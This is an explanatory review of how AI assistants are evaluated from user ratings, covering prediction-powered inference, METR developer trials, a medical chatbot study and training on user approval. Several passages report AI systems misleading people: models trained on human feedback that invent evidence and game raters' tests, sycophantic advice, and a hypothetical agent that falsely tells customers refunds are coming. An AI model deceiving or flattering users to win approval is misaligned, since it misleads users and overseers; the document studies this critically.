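Chen and colleagues trained small statistical models on the rated sessions to estimate ratings for the other 95%. The models used 15 features of each session: the user's tone, the number of messages, the kind of task, the seven faults, and five actions in git, the system that records changes to the code. GPT-5-mini labeled the tone, task and faults. The researchers also asked three larger language models to read the whole transcript and predict the rating directly.

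| Predictor | Correlation with actual rating | Average error in stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Claude 4 as AI judge | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| o3 as AI judge | 0.22 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as AI judge | 0.14 | 2.05 |

The AI judges' errors were much larger, mainly because the judges rated more harshly than users. For example, o3 rarely gave five stars. The trained models had learned from 1,747 real ratings that users usually give about four stars, but the judges did not have this information. A developer could correct a consistently harsh judge by adding a constant to its scores. Such a harshness error does not affect correlation with user ratings, and Claude 4 and logistic regression are practically tied on that measure.

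The random forest did somewhat better than the judges, though most of its features also came from a language model. Asking a language model specific questions and learning from real ratings how much weight to give each answer seems to work better than asking it for an overall judgment. Tone and code pushes were the most informative features. But a correlation of 0.29 means the predictions account for only about 8% of the variation in ratings. The judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

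### How prediction-powered inference works

Predictions this weak can't replace ratings, but they can still contribute some information. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to use predictions while correcting for their errors. PULSE applies it to each version of the agent separately:

estimate = mean rating + w × (mean prediction on unrated sessions − mean prediction on rated sessions)

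The weight *w* controls how much the predictions count. Suppose the rated sessions average 4.05 stars, and the model's predictions average 4.00 on those sessions and 3.90 on the unrated ones. With a weight of 1, the estimate is

4.05 + 1 × (3.90 − 4.00) = 3.95

The predictions suggest that the rated sessions happened to go slightly better than the rest, so the estimate moves down by a tenth of a star. A model whose predictions were always half a star too low would give the same estimate, because both averages would be half a star lower and their difference would not change.

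A weight of 1 can do harm if the predictions are poor, because it adds their noise to the estimate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise. Let *n* be the number of rated sessions, *N* the number of unrated ones, *s* the standard deviation of the ratings, *t* that of the predictions, and *r* the correlation between the two. The variance of the estimate is then

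s²/n − 2w·r·s·t/n + w²t²(1/n + 1/N)

The first term is the variance of a plain average of the ratings. The second is the gain from predictions that move with the ratings, and the third is the noise the predictions bring in. The sum is smallest when

w = (r·s/t) × N/(n + N)

and substituting this weight gives

variance = (s²/n) × (1 − r²N/(n + N))

The estimate's variance is the plain average's variance multiplied by 1 − r²N/(n + N). If the predictions are uncorrelated with the ratings, *r* is 0 and the estimate is as uncertain as the plain average. If the predictions are perfect, *r* is 1 and the variance is the same as if every user had left a rating.

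For OpenHands, *r* is 0.29 and there are about 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, so the variance factor is 1 − 0.084 × 20/21, or 0.92. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the intervals should become about 4% narrower, the same gain as increasing the number of ratings from 150 to 163. Even with unlimited unrated sessions, the intervals would be only 4.3% narrower. Halving the number of ratings needed would require predictions with a correlation of about 0.72.

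This calculation treats the best weight as known, but the developer has to estimate it from the same scarce ratings. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if ratings and predictions follow a normal distribution, the method beats a plain average only when their correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). With 150 ratings the threshold is 0.08, and the random forest's correlation is well above that. With 13 ratings it is 0.30, and predictions like these would make the estimate slightly worse. Star ratings aren't normally distributed, so the thresholds are only a guide.

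### Why the published intervals are so narrow

Chen and colleagues report that PULSE narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average, about ten times the 4% that their correlation implies. A reduction of that size would need a correlation of about 0.82, and the 65% reduction in the planning test would need 0.96.

The researchers attribute the variation between tests to how well the model explains each test's sessions. With 150 ratings per version, chance might move a correlation by about 0.1, which is far too little to explain that variation. The paper doesn't explain the overall size of the reduction. It reports that the researchers scored their models using cross-validation, in which a model predicts only sessions left out of its training, but it doesn't mention cross-validation for the intervals.

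The appendix contains a strong clue that the intervals used predictions on the model's own training data. For each group of rated sessions, it lists the share with each feature to four decimal places, and only certain group sizes can produce those shares. The shares for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, include 0.2491, 0.0904 and 0.0111, which are 135, 49 and 6 out of 542. Worked out this way, the groups are:

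| Group | Rated sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 542 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, first test | 731 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 without a plan (the control in two tests) | 231 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a plan | 243 |
| GPT-5 | 133 |
| Memory test | 73 and 52 |

The first four groups add up to exactly 1,747, the number of rated sessions in the dataset for training the satisfaction model. The GPT-5 and memory sessions were apparently not part of it. How much each interval shrank follows this division closely:

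| Test | Groups in the training data | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Both | 4.2% | 50.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 | Both | 3.6% | 17.6% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | One | 5.5% | 6.6% | 26.0% |
| Memory | Neither | 2.8% | 1.0% | 5.5% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which can keep splitting its training data until it has nearly isolated single sessions. It can therefore reproduce the ratings it was trained on almost exactly. Logistic regression can memorise much less because it has only 15 features to weigh. Its intervals shrank by 3% to 6% in every test, close to the 2.8% that the formula predicts. The random forest's intervals shrank by close to the predicted 4% only in the memory test, which was the only test where none of the sessions had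 been used to train it.

The result for GPT-5 also fits this explanation. If the control group's variance shrank as much as in the planning test and GPT-5's variance shrank by only the expected 8%, the interval would narrow by about 28%, close to the published 26%. The gap can't come from using more ratings in one interval than in the other, because that would also have narrowed the logistic regression intervals. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all four tests.

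Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call this mistake double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* and show on housing-price data that it makes intervals too narrow. The method uses the rated sessions to estimate how wrong the predictions are. If the model has memorised those sessions, its errors there look tiny, and the method treats its predictions on the thousands of unrated sessions as far more accurate than they are.

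This affects two of the study's conclusions. If the estimates stay the same but the intervals narrow by only 4%, the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 is 5.0 ± 7.6 points and the gain from showing a plan is 3.1 ± 5.4 points, so neither is statistically significant. The preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 remains significant, as it already was with ratings alone.

The researchers had 1,273 rated sessions for the two Claude models but used 150 per version, so that they could compare the two kinds of interval on equal terms. Using all the rated sessions, without any predictions, would have roughly halved the width of the interval, a much bigger gain than genuine predictions could offer.

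Developers can use every rating for both training and error correction without testing a model on sessions it was trained on. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the rated sessions into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each on nine of the parts. Each model predicts the ratings in the part it never saw, which gives a fair measure of its errors, and all ten predict ratings for the unrated sessions. The average of the predictions for the unrated sessions, corrected for the measured errors, is an unbiased estimate as long as the rated sessions are a random sample. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) recommends similar splitting when a developer adapts an existing model to the rated data. Chen and colleagues had already used held-out predictions, with five parts, to score their models.

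### Users who rate and users who don't

Prediction-powered inference also assumes that rated sessions are a random sample of all sessions. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing rated with unrated sessions. Ratings seem to come from more talkative or engaged users, but both sets of sessions show similar failures and a similar tone. The researchers conclude that users who don't leave ratings probably have much the same problems as those who do.

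The check is worth doing, but it covers only recorded features, which account for about 8% of the variation in ratings. Two sessions can match on all 15 features and leave one user delighted and the other annoyed. If the delighted user is more likely to leave a rating, the check won't detect this. Song and colleagues describe the assumption as largely untestable for this reason. They also show that when a user's chance of leaving a rating depends on what that rating would be, every method they tried is biased, including a plain average of the ratings.

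Predictions can expose some violations. In the worked example, they averaged 4.00 on rated sessions and 3.90 on unrated ones. If there were 150 rated sessions and the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.35 stars, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.10 would be strong evidence that the two kinds of session differ. It would also be a reason to doubt the adjusted figure of 3.95, because the adjustment removes only the part of the difference that the model can detect.

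Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, set out what a developer can know with no assumption about who rates. The lowest possible average is the one where every silent user would have given one star, and the highest is the one where they would all have given five. With 5% of sessions rated at an average of 4.07,

lowest = 0.05 × 4.07 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15

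highest = 0.05 × 4.07 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.95

Both extremes are implausible, but the ratings are consistent with everything between them. To narrow the range, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong add a language model's score for each transcript. The score can be inaccurate as long as, among equally satisfied users, it is unrelated to whether they leave a rating. In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, this made the range about 89% narrower. The same reduction here would leave a range of about 0.4 stars, still twice the estimated difference between the two Claude models. Even this weaker assumption is doubtful for OpenHands, because users who write more also seem to rate more often, and a score influenced by how much they write would violate it.

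This bias can be less of a problem in an A/B test, because only the difference between the versions matters. If satisfied users are overrepresented equally in both, much of the error cancels. That is less likely when the versions change how people use the agent. OpenHands asked for a rating after every piece of work, so users had more chances to leave one in longer sessions, and sessions with GPT-5 were shorter. GPT-5 had 133 rated sessions and its control group had 231. If both groups received equal traffic, GPT-5's users were much less likely to leave a rating, and the two sets of ratings may come from different kinds of users.

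Chen and colleagues also randomised sessions instead of people, so one user could use both versions. After a good session with one version, a user may judge the other more harshly. The 1,747 rated sessions came from fewer than 1,000 people, so the ratings are also less independent than the intervals assume.

### User ratings and benchmark scores

Chen and colleagues then asked whether benchmarks would have predicted users' preferences between models. They sorted the sessions by task type and matched each type with a benchmark, such as SWE-bench for fixing reported problems. The table shows how many percentage points user satisfaction and benchmark scores changed from the older model to the newer one. Continuous integration runs automatic checks whenever someone changes a project's code.

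| Task | Claude 3.7 to 4: users | Claude 3.7 to 4: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: users | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing code | +24.2 | +22.8 | +4.0 | +21.8 |
| Fixing continuous integration | +20.0 | −4.4 | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing reported problems | +15.7 | +12.4 | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | +14.1 | +9.7 | −6.1 | +15.8 |
| Web research | +11.6 | 0.0 | −7.8 | +14.6 |
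| Administrative tasks | +4.1 | +2.3 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6 | −5.5 | −17.9 | +19.0 |

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven kinds of task. The researchers report a correlation between user preferences and benchmark results of 0.66 for the two Claude models and −0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 (−0.11 in the main text). They call the second result an anti-correlation and a sign of the limits of benchmarks.

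The evidence for that is weak. Each correlation uses only seven data points, so the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from −0.18 to 0.94, and the one around −0.18 runs from −0.82 to 0.66. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero, and the two don't differ reliably from each other. The negative sign may also be a mistake, because the differences in the table give correlations of 0.63 and 0.30. In both comparisons, user ratings and benchmark scores changed in the same direction on four of the seven tasks.

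The individual user figures are also noisy, since some are based on as few as 35 ratings. If that means 35 per version, the margin of error is about 13 to 16 points, judging by the intervals in the main tests. Most of the user differences are smaller than that or not much larger.

The benchmark and user ratings disagree most on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark and about 18 points lower with users. This may be more than noise, because the benchmark measures how well an agent writes a software library on its own, whereas OpenHands users sent a median of ten messages per session. An agent could be better at completing a fixed specification and worse at working with someone who is still deciding what they want. Low ratings alone don't show that this happened, and they are weak evidence of whether the finished code was correct.

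All three models date from 2025, and developers have released several generations since, so the results don't show which current model programmers would prefer.

### Experiments that measure every session

Some developers avoid the shortage of ratings by measuring an outcome that every session produces. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes an A/B test that ran from 7 April to 8 May 2026 on a conversational property-search service. One group of users saw recommended homes reordered by a language model, and the other saw them in the original order. Across more than 200,000 sets of recommendations, reordering raised the click rate by 5.3% relative to the original order. Users who saw the reordered homes also scheduled more visits, which is better evidence than clicks that the recommendations suited them.

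A test of that size can detect such a small change because every recommendation provides a data point, whether or not the user clicks. If a tenth of recommendations originally drew a click, a 5.3% relative rise would take the rate from 10% to 10.53%. By the formula at the start of this section, detecting that rise takes about 52,000 recommendations per version, which the service could collect in a month. If the test had instead used feedback that only 5% of users gave, with the same 10% base rate, it would have needed over a million recommendations per version.

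Clicks and scheduled visits suit a property search, but a general assistant has no obvious equivalent. *BoRP* notes that a long session may mean the user is absorbed or confused, and that developers have to wait too long to see whether users return. It instead estimates satisfaction for every session from a language model's internal activations, so an A/B test can use all of the traffic. This makes the test more sensitive, but any bias in the estimates carries over into the result. For example, if the estimates are too high for wordy replies, a wordier version will win whether or not users like it. Prediction-powered inference can correct for this bias with a small random sample of real ratings, but it makes the confidence intervals wider again.

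Even a precise test only identifies the version that scores best on the chosen measure. In 2025, for example, one version of ChatGPT did better in A/B tests, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it flattered users.

Researchers can also recruit people who agree to rate every session. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience worked on software problems with one of three agents, without knowing which, and then filled in a questionnaire. The results suggest that better interaction raised satisfaction more than better problem-solving, though the work felt like more effort when the agent asked more clarifying questions. Every participant gave an opinion, which removes the bias from users who don't leave ratings. But the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, so participants judged help with tasks they had not chosen.

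## Whether people can tell that an answer helped them

A rating records what a user believes about an answer, which can be wrong. Researchers can find out how often it is wrong only by measuring the same work a second way, such as with a log of the time it took or a diagnosis agreed by doctors. Where they have made that comparison, people judged some aspects of an answer well and misjudged others badly, and collecting more ratings does not correct the misjudgements.

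### Developers' estimates of the time they saved

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, mostly bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

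Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Both can inflate studies that count lines of code or completed changes. The trial measured

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The effect was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so AI made these developers slower. The table applies the various forecasts and the result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

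| | Minutes with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers' estimate after the study matters most for user feedback. By then they had finished an average of eight or nine tasks each with AI, and their estimate had barely changed.

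The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. But to know how much time AI saved, a developer has to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and nobody did the same task twice.

Screen recordings suggest why developers may not have noticed the extra time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said the work took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease, but if the work felt easier, that could explain why they thought it was faster.

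Participants also reported their own completion times, and the recordings served as a check. The trial therefore compares two kinds of human report: the time people noted for each task and their overall impression at the end. People can note how long a task took far more reliably than they can estimate how long it would have taken without help.

The sample was small, and the setting was hard for the AI tools of the time. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them very well. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code.

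### How the speed result has changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who between them worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give the results, in which a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Trial and group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
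| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results rules out an effect of zero. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, and that its own figures understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

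Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer leaves two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5%.

This argument depends on the developers' expectations being accurate, because they held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. If they were no better in the second trial, the missing tasks may not have been the ones with the largest gains. METR also had more trouble measuring time than before, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

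METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which no one had to give up AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it does not estimate the gain over working without AI.

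The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a description of AI tools. There is less new evidence about a separate result, the gap of 39 percentage points between what developers believed and what happened. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both estimates and measured times from the same people.

### Larger gains in surveys than in experiments

Surveys have meanwhile reported much larger gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work, and the median answer was that it made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the usual time, even though the project had little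 need for one.

METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more on at least two measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so selection bias is likely.

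Two reviews of research on AI coding tools find the same pattern more widely. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reports that positive results are most common in studies of perceived productivity, while objective measures yield many more neutral and negative results. Survey wording may contribute, because a developer who loses an hour to a bad suggestion can only disagree with the statement "the assistant saved me time", and the researcher may then count that answer as no effect.

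*Vibe Coding* (2026) finds a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the largest reported gain, 50% among Anthropic's employees, and the smallest measured one, which was METR's slowdown. It attributes the gap entirely to the method of measurement because the models were of similar age. That conclusion is too strong, since the two groups also did different work on different code. METR's first trial is better evidence because its estimates and measurements came from the same 16 people.

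Users can be satisfied with a tool even if they don't think it saves them much time, so a high satisfaction score isn't proof of time saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of engineers surveyed about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were satisfied or very satisfied with it, yet about 60% reported saving less than an hour. They may have valued other benefits, such as less tedious work.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

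Programmers can run the code they get, but members of the public who ask a chatbot about symptoms usually have no way to test the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a patient at home, and agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

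The Oxford-led team randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the patient.

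| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users had named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have.

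A model's good score when tested alone was therefore a poor guide to how much it helped people, and so was its score on exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied differently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did, whereas real people were split. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people typically scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. This is a reason to be cautious about any benchmark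 that uses a language model to play the user, including the customer-service tests described earlier.

### Where the exchange broke down

Some of the loss occurred before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Across all the conversations, the three models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 91% to 99% when given the full scenario.

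The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Other replies focused on one incidental term in the message, or added wrong suggestions to a correct answer after the user gave more detail.

Most of the correct answers that were lost were lost after the models gave their advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants named one in their final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants' own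 judgement added very little. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The participants were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms and were not ill themselves. A person in pain might describe the problem more fully and read the reply more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. The models date from 2024 and are several generations old. A newer model could ask better questions, which would help with the symptoms users left out. It could also give one clear recommendation instead of a list, but this would help only if the recommendation was right, because the user still couldn't check it. Bean and colleagues consider it an open question whether better models will do better with real users or only widen the gap between a model's knowledge and what people get from it.

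### Confident wording and hidden errors

Confident answers had already misled raters in earlier experiments. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in models' answers and another group to score each answer overall from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a model could score well overall while getting facts wrong.

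The researchers then told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing the raters this instruction. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Raters missed factual errors overall, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer.

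Raters also gave higher overall scores to answers that seemed more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. That correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts is stronger evidence of bias.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training exploits such weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. The researchers trained small models this way, either to answer two-choice questions about a long passage and argue for the answer, or to write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

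Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. The table shows approval as a change in percentage points and gives the other figures before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward signal | Raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong work that raters approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, public votes between chatbots | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
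| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After one of the training runs, raters were wrong on the reading questions 58.5% of the time, even with the passage in front of them. Guessing at random would have made them wrong half the time, so the model's arguments left them worse off than guessing.

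The trained reading models' answers contained invented evidence, selective quotations from the passage and consistent arguments for false conclusions. For programming, Wen and colleagues noticed in a pilot study that raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. To imitate this, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The resulting programs contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for and were harder to read, and some wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote.

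The models in both studies are very old, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. But Zhou and colleagues had a similar result in a more recent study, in which people who played the customer rated as successful most of the sessions that failed the benchmark's imperfect check. Replacing the raters with AI judges would not remove the problem, since Lukassen and colleagues found that tone and invented citations could still mislead them in 2026.

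### What a public vote records

The public votes that Wen and colleagues used came from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models side by side and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking by giving each model a strength, such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths. Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 0.41 gives about 60%.

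Visitors write their own requests, so they know what they wanted, while a hired rater has to guess. But a vote records only which answer the visitor preferred after reading them. The visitor may not have checked the facts, run the code or acted on the advice.

Length and formatting also affect votes. The site's operators reported in 2024 that longer answers tended to win, and that headings, bold text and lists had smaller effects. To correct for this, they add a term for each feature to the formula. For length, *a* − *b* becomes

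a − b + c × (difference in length)

and the votes determine *c* along with the strengths. If a model wins 60% of its votes only because it writes more, the length term accounts for the advantage and the two strengths come out equal. The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves, because some answers are longer for the good reason that they cover more of the question.

If people's preference for longer answers isn't corrected, models trained on their feedback can learn it. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, learned to write longer and worse answers.

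### Advice that users like too much

Some bad advice contains no factual error for a rater to find. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared advice from a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic model about conflicts with other people. A sycophantic model tends to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In two experiments, participants rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted that model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict.

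The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. The researchers suggest this may partly explain the effect, by keeping users focused on their own side of the story. They found the effect across a broad population, not only among vulnerable people or those with little experience of technology.

This result is especially troublesome for developers who use return visits to check their ratings. If people who enjoy flattering advice both rate it highly and come back for more, explicit and implicit feedback will both be better for the worse adviser. OpenAI had this problem with the flattering version of ChatGPT that it withdrew in 2025.

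The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they later did. People are also sometimes right not to apologise. Still, a user probably could not discover the harm from the conversation alone, because it doesn't show how the other person saw the quarrel.

### What users are in a position to judge

People are much better at noticing when an answer does not address their request. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters one answer to the request and one that a model had written for a different request. The raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. They also agreed closely about whether a model had refused to answer (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less about whether it had made a factual error (0.64), which takes knowledge or research to find.

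Users are also good at seeing whether a result fits work they know well. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time the AI had saved them, but they could recognise code that did not belong in their project. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. They said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, which an outside grader would probably have lacked too.

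The difference is what the user can check the answer against. People can compare an answer with their own request, or a suggestion with a project they have maintained for years. To spot a hidden error, they would need the correct answer, and if they had it, they often would not have asked. One judgement can also affect another: the raters in the attention check marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can be true. A user's complaint that an answer is "wrong" may therefore be good evidence that it failed them but weak evidence that it contained a false statement.

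Asking people later can help identify errors they have since discovered, such as the kettle refund, but it doesn't help measure time saved. For that, a developer needs to compare the work with similar tasks done without AI, as METR's trials did.

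## Training assistants on user approval

Mistaken ratings do little damage if developers only read them, but training on them can teach a model to win approval with bad answers, as Wen and colleagues showed with hired raters. Several companies have since trained assistants on their own users' reactions and published some of the results.

### From reactions to a reward signal

A reward signal is a score that makes a model's higher-scored answers more likely during training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta made one from the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply:

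1. Meta collected the reactions. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, but the chatbot has enough users to supply plenty of them.
2. It trained a small language model to predict hearts from a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised their share of the examples to 10%. The resulting reward model can score any reply, including one that no user has seen. Given a reply that got a heart and one that didn't, it scores the first higher about 85% of the time.
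3. It combined this score with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which came from models trained on experts' judgements.
4. It trained the chatbot's language model towards all three. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the best-scoring answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

In simplified form, the combined score is

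total = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × predicted approval

Meta kept the first two weights fixed and compared three values of *w*: 0, 0.1 and 0.3. (It actually applied each score to its own set of prompts, so no single answer received all three.)

A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most users who left none probably just hadn't bothered. The reward model therefore learned when people tend to use hearts as well as what they like. Han and colleagues found that users often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly.

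### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a support agent completes 70% of the refunds customers request. It tells those customers that their money is on its way, and 80% of them give a thumbs-up. It tells the other customers that the refund failed, and only 30% of them give a thumbs-up. Overall, 65% of customers give a thumbs-up, and 86% of those customers got their refund, so the rating is a fairly good sign of success.

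Now the developer trains the agent to earn thumbs-up. The agent can't fix the payment system, so it learns to tell every customer that the money is on its way. Approval rises to 80%, while the share of completed refunds stays at 70%. Of the customers who give a thumbs-up, 70% have received their refund, the same share as among all customers, so the rating no longer provides any information about success. It had tracked success only because the agent told customers the truth, and training for approval taught the agent to stop doing so.

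The reward model adds another source of error. Its predictions may stop matching what users like, or users may like answers that don't help them. Meta's experiment provides evidence on both.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
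| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in hearts predicted by the reward model | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

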